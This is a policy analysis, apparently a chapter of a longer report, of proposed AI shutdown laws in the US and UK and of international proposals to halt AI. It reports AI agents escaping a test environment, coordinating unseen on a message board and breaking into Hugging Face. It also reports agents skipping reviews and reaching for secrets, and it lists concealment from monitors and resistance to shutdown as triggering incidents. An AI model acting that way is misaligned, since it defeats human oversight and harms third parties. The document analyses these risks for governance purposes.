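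### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order a shutdown.

The act covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that is 50 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 208 days. The 100-day training run from the introduction would cost $48 million, so the act would not cover the resulting model. The company must also offer the system to others, for example as an online service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous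 calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

If officials use the current cloud price, a model just above the cost threshold will drop below it as computing gets cheaper, although the model is no less dangerous. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a new model would be exempt in its first months, when people know least about it, because it has no revenue from the year before. CISA could fix both problems when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the act's passage and every year after that.

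Companies under the act would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the system down.

CISA would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. The list does not include stopping a training run.

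The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which must take one of four forms:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
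- People lose control of the system, which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without permission.

Only the second form requires any harm, so fairly ordinary misbehaviour could qualify as a loss of control. Miller reports in *Cyber security* that his security company, HelmGuard, caught its own AI agents skipping required reviews and changing colleagues' code. One agent tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. If a model covered by the act did the same, the Secretary could probably call it a loss of control.

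### The order, the appeal and the fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks compliance by audit or inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

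A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is denied. A company could therefore be shut down for a week before it gets an answer. It also has 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. It could do so on the first day and ask the judges to suspend the order, but the bill sets no deadline for their ruling. The bill also doesn't limit how long an order can last or provide compensation for a mistaken one.

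The act sets fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would ruin a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day. But a leading developer with revenue of, say, $50 billion a year earns $137 million a day, so the fine would take about 15% of its revenue. If an order stopped all its services, the company would lose less money by ignoring the order and paying the fine.

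Apart from the fine, the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the order, and executives who ignore a judge risk being held in contempt. The fine would do little in the first days of an emergency anyway, because it requires notice and a hearing first. If Congress wanted the fine itself to deter the largest companies, it could set it as a share of revenue.

### Would the act have covered the Hugging Face breach?

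In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

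Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the breach as a reason for the bill. But the sponsors' copy has a drafting stamp dated July 13, about a week before the disclosure. The breach may explain why they introduced the bill when they did, but it probably had little influence on the text.

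This could be why the text fits the breach so badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out two obstacles to applying it. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws), but OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. The act also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model.

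The government could reply that the act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a test is hardly controlled once the agents are inside another company's computers. But the act doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation qualified. The second obstacle might no longer apply if any model in the attack was already on sale. Lieu's office blames GPT-5.6 Sol, while other accounts refer to experimental or unreleased models.

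Homeland Security would then have to show that one of the four kinds of incident had occurred. Loss of control seems the obvious choice, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it" (Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*). OpenAI had told its agents to hack, though presumably not to hack Hugging Face. Concealment is also possible, because the agents used their message board for days unnoticed, though that doesn't prove they were hiding it.

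Even if the act did apply, an order could come only after the break-in. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and an attack like this one would usually be over by then. An order could still prevent the next attack, and there may have been an earlier attack. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that researchers attributed more than 2,000 malicious packages, uploaded to the software library RubyGems in May, to a swarm of OpenAI agents. If the researchers are right, a reporting duty that covered tests might have alerted officials two months before the Hugging Face breach.

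Congress could solve most of this with two amendments. The first would classify any test in which a system enters an outsider's computers without permission as an incident. The second would extend the act to models that companies use only internally, and it matters more because a developer's most capable model is often not yet released.

### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and the FRONTIER Act

Even without a shutdown law, the US government has already restricted AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on government instructions. Rep. Ted Lieu's office attributes this to the models' hacking abilities, and complains that the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, described it as a decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 (Westminster Brief's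 *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)).

American export rules can treat giving a controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. As a result, a company that could not check every user's nationality might have to close the service to everyone.

An export law is poorly suited to ordering an AI shutdown. It is meant to keep technology away from foreigners, so it does little about a model that is dangerous in American hands or out of anyone's control. The main export-control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on court review, so Anthropic would have had fewer ways to challenge a mistake than it would under Lieu's bill.

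Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the problem with Anthropic's models. But the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of what they could do, and under the bill the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act when a system poses a "credible risk". In the bill, that phrase applies to the gentler measures that CISA might require companies to build, not to emergency orders.

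The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also introduced in July, comes closer to what Carson described. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The government could therefore intervene before any harm occurred, and during development as well as after release.

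Officials can investigate an incident that has already happened, but a risk of catastrophe is harder to prove because it is a forecast, and experts may disagree about it. The FRONTIER Act would give the government somewhat better evidence than it has now, because it would also require developers to report incidents and let licensed outside organisations review their safety practices. If an inspector found that agents in a test could reach the internet, that would be concrete enough to justify a short suspension.

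### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on protecting essential services from cyberattacks. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, plus one independent. The campaign group ControlAI worked on it with Sobel.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let regulations give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres run. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

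- There is a security or operational compromise of a relevant computer network.
- An AI system has caused it or contributed to it.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses soon afterwards. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown they could not restart until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would be an offence.

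The exercises are an advantage over the American bill, which requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a system down but never to use it in a drill. Operators often don't discover that an emergency procedure fails until they practise it. The British test for ordering a shutdown is also better matched to the danger. It requires a threat of catastrophe, so an agent that skips a code review would not meet it, but the minister can act before the catastrophe happens.

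Under the amendment, operators could apply to the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation, but only when the minister has used enforcement powers, such as closing premises, against a suspected offender. An operator that obeyed the original direction would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, which rarely leads to compensation.

The amendment has the same gap as the American bill. It covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. If a developer's unreleased model broke out of a test in a British data centre and attacked a hospital, the minister could not use the power.

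| Power | What it could stop | What must happen first | Does it cover models that only the developer uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Commercial models with over $100 million of compute | A covered incident | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | A company's AI development | An imminent catastrophic risk | Apparently yes |
| US export restrictions of June 2026 | Access to two named models | Officials judge the models too capable | Unclear |
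| UK amendment | Data centres and the AI systems they run | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | No |

ControlAI stresses another feature. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that the amendment defines superintelligence, possibly for the first time in any law. In fact it only lists systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'" among the subjects of a six-monthly report to Parliament. (Sobel also planned a separate bill to halt the development of superintelligence.)

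### The British government's answer

The House of Commons debated Sobel's amendment on June 16, 2026. In early September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar one in the House of Lords that covered AI systems and data centres. He argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

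The government rejected the idea on September 11. A spokesperson replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is true but only partly relevant, because Clement-Jones wanted a way to stop one malfunctioning system in an emergency, a much smaller task than turning off AI. The reply is stronger for attacks from abroad. If agents in an American data centre attacked a British power company, a minister could shut down every data centre in Britain without stopping them. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a related argument that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology.

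Ministers may already have some of this power. A separate part of the Bill lets them give directions to regulated companies in the interests of national security, and a court might accept that these can include an order to shut down. But a general power does not ensure that data centres have shutdown equipment or that anyone has practised using it. That preparation was the most useful part of the amendment, because Parliament can pass an emergency law much faster than operators can install and test a shutdown system.

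The government chose to seek information about AI failures instead of a new power to stop them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment the government proposed on October 19 was meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Miller says the resulting clause would let the government gather information when an incident involves a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example, he replied that he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause gives officials very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

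The shutdown proposal itself is dead, according to TechRadar. The Bill was apparently not yet law at the start of December, since IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming". That article followed a major AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must always retain control over AI, and proposed an international agreement under which people could tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". He did not revive the proposed domestic shutdown power.

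### What else stops with a data centre

Unlike shutting down one AI model, shutting down a data centre affects everyone whose computers are in the building, many of whom may have nothing to do with AI. The Bill's rules cover data centres of one megawatt or more, which is far smaller than the sites where companies train leading models, so many of the data centres the government could shut down would be ordinary ones.

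Britain would be badly exposed to a shutdown order. The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins told the Commons that about 55% of central government organisations have more than 60% of their systems in the cloud, the vast majority with two American companies. Onwurah added that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. If a minister shut down one of their large sites, tax records, hospital appointments and card payments could fail at the same time. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* makes the same point about financial institutions, whose customers would also be affected.

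Cloud companies can move a customer's work to another data center if the first one fails, but usually only if the customer has paid for a backup. A runaway AI system might have one. If the operator's software automatically restarted the AI agents elsewhere, shutting down the data center would hurt customers without a backup, such as a small charity, and leave the agents running. An order to shut down one data center would therefore also have to forbid restarting the AI system elsewhere, so someone would have to be able to identify the system. If someone can identify it, it would usually be enough to stop the system and leave the data center on.

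This leaves two situations in which shutting down a whole data centre makes sense. One is a specialised AI site, where nearly all the chips belong to one developer and few outsiders would suffer. The other is a site where nobody can tell which programs the AI has taken over. Hospitals and banks that use the site would then be running on compromised computers, and leaving those computers on might do more harm than shutting them down.

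A law could require the minister to try the narrowest measure first, unless there is good reason to think it would fail. It could also require operators to keep a list of customers who cannot safely lose power. The American bill goes some way towards this by requiring CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup, but the British amendment had no equivalent.

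### False assurance and misuse

Thierer's main criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act is that it could create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He thinks companies would do only what the government required instead of competing to be safer. That can happen with detailed safety standards, but it seems unlikely here because a company that has to keep an off-switch still has strong commercial reasons to make a model that never needs to be shut down.

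However, the law's name could falsely reassure the public. The government could stop a dangerous AI system only after something had gone wrong, and only if the system was expensive to train, on sale and bringing in at least $500 million a year. Once the law had passed, many people would assume that the government could stop any dangerous system, and legislators might then feel less pressure to deal with unreleased models.

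Thierer also doubts that officials could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He is probably right about an attack that lasts minutes, since the Secretary would have to find out what had happened and consult two other officials. A company can stop its own model much sooner. But the agents in the Hugging Face breach were active for days, so an order could have helped if someone had noticed them.

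His warning about misuse is more serious. Reason recalls a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because people feared for free speech. The AI bill would let a political appointee shut down a service that millions of people use to find information and to write. Suppose a chatbot embarrasses the president a month before an election. An administration that wanted to punish the developer could look for an occasion when the model had concealed something from a monitoring tool, declare a covered incident, and order a shutdown. The developer would have a good First Amendment case and could also argue that the order was disproportionate, but it might not win until after the election.

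The bill's supporters have a good answer to the general objection, though not to the faults in the text. The government restricted Anthropic's models in June without a law written for that purpose. Rejecting a shutdown law will not prevent shutdowns, and may leave officials to carry them out under laws with fewer safeguards. Lieu's bill would at least require officials to consult, act proportionately and report to Congress, and it would allow court challenges. But officials could still use export law after the bill passed, unless Congress also barred this.

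Congress could make abuse harder without weakening the power much. Orders could expire after three days unless a judge extended them, the same limit proposed for state halts in the section on the right to compute. Concealment and loss of control could justify an order only when they create a serious danger. The government could pay for losses from an order that a court later found unjustified, which would make officials more careful about issuing one. At $137 million a day, a mistaken three-day shutdown of a leading developer would cost taxpayers about $411 million.

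Thierer fears that the law would make American developers fall behind Chinese ones, which it would not cover. Reason compares AI to commercial drones, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for American weakness in that industry. But drone companies had to wait for permission before they could operate, while an AI company could go on selling its models until an incident occurred. It would also cost developers little to be able to stop models on servers they own or rent, as Anthropic did in June. The larger economic drawback is that a bank or hospital may hesitate to depend on a model that officials can switch off.

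Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects the opposite. He argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers who can stop their agents will win customers their rivals can't. If he were right, developers would have good reason to build off-switches without a law. A law would still help customers, who cannot easily check whether a company's off-switch works.

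Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. This shows strong support for the general idea, but not necessarily for this bill's definitions or its limited right of appeal.

### The bills in December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3, 2027, because he would otherwise have to reintroduce it. He had some Republican support besides Moran's. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky also wants developers to have an off-switch, although he and Lieu both oppose slowing AI development in general.

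The bill's chances in the House should improve in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and their House members elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Moran will help lead a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, according to Lau and colleagues. The obstacle is President Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". If he vetoed the bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. If every House member voted and all 259 Democrats supported the override, it would also need 31 Republican votes there.

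Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November, according to Saxena. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised version, but a week later there was still no bill text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. It is unclear whether the revised bill would keep the suspension power.

Some governments may get off-switches more simply, by requiring them in contracts for the AI systems they buy. This takes no new power over the industry, but it protects only the government's own systems. In September Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the AI systems that the state buys, including consideration of a "kill switch" for some of them. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission a broader power to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

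### Published weights

No shutdown order can recall an open-weight model, because its weights are an ordinary file that people can copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a disk that anyone can buy. Copying it at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. The developer cannot see who has made further copies or where those copies are. If 10,000 people had downloaded the model and 99% of them obeyed an order to delete it, 100 people would still have it, and any of them could make more copies.

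A shutdown order could still limit the use of a model whose weights have been published. The developer could close its own online service, platforms such as Hugging Face could remove the weights, and large cloud companies could refuse to run the model. This would make it harder for a criminal to run thousands of agents at once, which takes many chips. It would not stop someone who needed only one copy and had the hardware at home or in a country that ignored the order. Chip-level off-switches that permitted only approved models could in theory stop those copies, but nobody has built them. The same problem arises when a model's weights are stolen.

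The AI Kill Switch Act deals with open weights only indirectly. A developer that gives its model away may fall outside the act, because it may earn less than $500 million from the model and a download may not count as a "hosted service" or a similar way of offering the system. CISA would have to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, so it could bring open-weight developers under the act. But they could never comply fully, because they cannot switch off other people's copies. Unless CISA limited the duty to the copies a developer runs itself, the rule would in effect ban companies from publishing the weights of their largest models.

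Such a ban would have a drawback. After the breach, Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued that AI safety depends on giving "every defender, everywhere" broad access to AI. Security teams can study an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and nobody can cut them off from it. A bank that fears a government shutdown might choose an open-weight model for the same reason, so a law that made hosted models less reliable could push customers towards models that no one can shut down.

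Whether the ban is worth that drawback depends on the model. If a model helps programmers find mistakes, the benefits of publication to defenders may well outweigh the risks. If it could help an amateur make a pathogen, a shutdown power that begins after an incident is useless once the weights are public. The government would have to act before publication, which the FRONTIER Act might allow but the AI Kill Switch Act would not. Neither act could stop a developer in another country from publishing a similar model.

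## An international off-switch and a global halt

A country that can shut down its own dangerous models is still exposed to those trained abroad. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, therefore wants states to build a shared ability to stop frontier AI everywhere.

### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes an Off Switch from a Halt. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let countries stop dangerous AI activity together if they decided to. A Halt is a decision to use it to stop frontier AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to believe they can continue without a catastrophe.

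Barnett and Scher prefer this to three other scenarios. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies carry on much as they do now. Under a Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI development slow by threatening each other's projects. The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of the main dangers. "Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

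| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They prefer a Halt mainly because it reduces the risk of losing control. They think developers are on course to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it, and that human extinction is the default result, whoever builds it first.

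The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements and depend heavily on that premise. Someone who expects companies to learn to control their systems in time would see much less benefit in a Halt. The low rating for war also looks optimistic. It is plausible if every major power has accepted the Halt, but not if some countries have to impose it on others.

The Off Switch needs less agreement than the Halt. Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it chooses to, and the same tools would help governments keep dangerous models from terrorists. But even an unused off-switch would be a burden, because countries would have to register their chips and admit foreign inspectors long before anyone agreed to a Halt.

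### Building the off-switch

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures and grades the technical readiness of each. Fifteen face no technical obstacle, 12 need significant work, and eight have no working prototype. The table shows the measures that matter most for a Halt.

| Task | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
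|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Track shipments; inspect data centres | | Track chips through their own hardware |
| Gather chips | Monitor a data centre continuously | Move chips into declared data centres | |
| Verify use | Restrict a whole data centre | Make chips that can only run inference | Monitor chips through their hardware or software |
| Restrict production | Detect new chip factories; confirm that a factory has shut | Control equipment; inspect factories | Check that new chips have the required controls |
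| Cap training | Set a compute limit | Decide which data centres to monitor | Monitor consumer computers |
| Restrict research | Keep track of leading researchers | Ban dangerous lines of research | |

A measure can be technically ready but not in place. Governments know how to inspect a data centre, for example, but no international body has the right to inspect one for banned AI training.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these measures in a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, and other countries would join later.

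The coalition would begin by finding the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data and whistleblowers' tips, and inspectors could demand to see suspicious sites. Location tracking through the chips themselves has improved since Barnett and colleagues gave it their lowest grade. But Nvidia runs the tool already in commercial use, so China would have little reason to trust the results.

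Owners would then have to gather their chips in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Verifying what the chips do is harder. Inspectors must tell inference on existing models from training new ones, preferably without learning the owner's commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors constant physical access, then rely more on tamper-resistant chip features once engineers have developed them. A cruder method is to limit the connections between chips, which would hamper large training runs much more than inference.

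New chips are easier to control than old ones, because few factories can make them. The draft treaty would track each chip from the factory to a monitored site. Barnett and colleagues also describe a stronger option, a moratorium on producing AI chips. Rival states could check from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had stopped, without looking inside anyone's data centre. But a moratorium has to start early to be useful. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years.

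If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. They could then disrupt the project using "other means at their disposal", which presumably include cyberattacks and military force. Embedded off-switches would be a less forceful way to stop chips in a hostile country, but so far they have only been proposed.

### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft treaty divides training runs by size:

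- Up to 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the coalition must approve and monitor the run.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned.

The ban would apply to models that were already fairly ordinary in 2025. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. These are four and five times the cap. The leading models of 2026 probably used far more. The introduction's example of 10,000 chips running for 100 days would use 86 times the cap.

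Under the cap of 10^24 FLOP, the largest legal training run would cost about $1.1 million. This assumes a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, runs at half that speed in practice and costs $2 an hour, so the run would take about 556,000 chip-hours. The AI Kill Switch Act, by comparison, would cover only models that cost more than $100 million.

The limit on unmonitored clusters fits the cap reasonably well, because sixteen such chips at full speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so a small laboratory could easily do a run that needs approval without anyone noticing.

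Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because models trained at the cap will become more capable as algorithms improve. Countries could change the thresholds later. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

The most unusual part of the treaty is its ban on some kinds of research. Developers would have to stop work on more efficient general-purpose AI, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would also rely on intelligence and whistleblowers.

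### Compute caps before and beside MIRI's

Others have proposed compute caps. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and others, would prevent superintelligence for two decades through a treaty and a licensing system based on compute.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues more narrowly for preventing AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. According to Barnett and colleagues' summary, his plan would use mechanisms in the hardware to enforce caps on the compute used to create AI systems, and would increase developers' legal liability for systems that are autonomous, general and intelligent.

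The liability rules give companies a reason to build safer kinds of AI instead of stopping. A hospital might get an excellent diagnostic model that cannot do anything else or act on its own. But Aguirre's caps depend on hardware controls that do not yet work, so inspectors would probably have to enforce the caps at first.

### Plan A, a slowdown instead of a halt

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed alternative, *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the strategy "Plan A" and says it is a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests.

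Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to secure data centres that both sides can audit. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, they also pause all new training while they negotiate. They then resume training under a shared limit on AI capabilities, which they raise together.

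In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people. For roughly ten years, these systems work on how to make superintelligence safe. Their operators keep them in data centres they should be unable to escape, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them.

MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most about a global halt. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for safety research an irresponsible gamble, because early AGI may be neither trustworthy nor controllable. AI weak enough to be safe may also be too weak to solve the problem. The AI Futures Project worries more that a complete pause would collapse within about a decade and lead to another race. It recommends a full stop, which it calls Plan S, to anyone who expects the deal to last and thinks more capable AI would not help much with safety.

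Plan A is therefore far less restrictive about hardware. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a limit that lets compute production grow fourfold each year, faster than the tripling of the world's stock that Epoch AI estimated for 2025. By 2032 the United States alone could have five billion H100-equivalents, more than 300 times the world's stock in January 2026. If the deal then broke down, the race would restart with far more computing power.

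The scenario's solution is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal ended, each country would destroy its own chips to keep them from the other. This might work in theory, but each government would have to put its most valuable industry within reach of its main rival and be willing to destroy that industry if the deal ended.

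Plan A does not restrict consumer chips at first. It estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. If production were on course to reach about twice today's level, governments would limit it with tradable permits or make manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, this would happen in the mid-2030s.

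After 2030, Plan A would also ban companies from training new open-weight models. Developers would have to publish their algorithms instead, so that any company with enough compute could build a similar model. Alexander fears that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without the publication rule, which would concentrate power.

### A switch for each country

Under Plan A, chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time. A scheme with more members could give every participating state a switch. This would solve the problem of an off-switch that only Washington controls, because each country could stop the others' chips without their permission.

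An international off-switch also lets each country harm the others. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that either the United States or China could easily cripple the other's economy, though it would damage its own as well. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain an advantage by stopping everyone's chips.

Both countries can already do each other enormous harm with missiles, cyberattacks and trade embargoes, and mostly refrain. But stopping chips seems less drastic than firing missiles, so a leader might be more willing to do it. The danger also grows with the number of switches. If each country with a switch had a 2% chance each year of stopping the chips for a bad reason, the chance of at least one such shutdown in ten years would be 33% with two countries and 64% with five.

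Requiring every country to agree to a shutdown would prevent any one country from imposing it alone, but a country that was breaking the rules could then veto its own shutdown. A compromise would let any one country stop the chips for a few days, but require others to agree before the shutdown could continue.

### The Sanders and Casar ban

The main American bill for a permanent ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 23, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

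Individuals who violate the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces it to dissolve. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

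With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters. The sponsors' announcement describes AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a bill summary whose definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include much of what people call AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that it includes some models already on sale.

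A definition based on ability also makes it hard to know in advance whether a training run is legal, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. MIRI's compute cap avoids this problem, but it also bans large models that would have been harmless.

The bill would apply only within the United States, but would make it national policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump, who opposes restricting AI, could veto it. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027.

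### Would governments have to watch everyone's computers?

Critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules resemble those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and buyers register with the government and accept inspections, and most other people barely notice. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, so a laptop or phone that costs less does not contain one. He adds that the Trump administration had already required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and security as a condition of some sales to China, and that almost nobody objected.

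His comparison with the Xanax rules is convincing for the factories and data centres that Plan A would regulate at first. He admits that the ban on new open-weight models is a real loss of freedom, and that governments might eventually tax consumer hardware. But the Xanax rules do not give a foreign government a way to shut down the pharmacy. People also use AI to write private letters, so governments would need strict limits on what inspectors could learn about the people who use a data centre.

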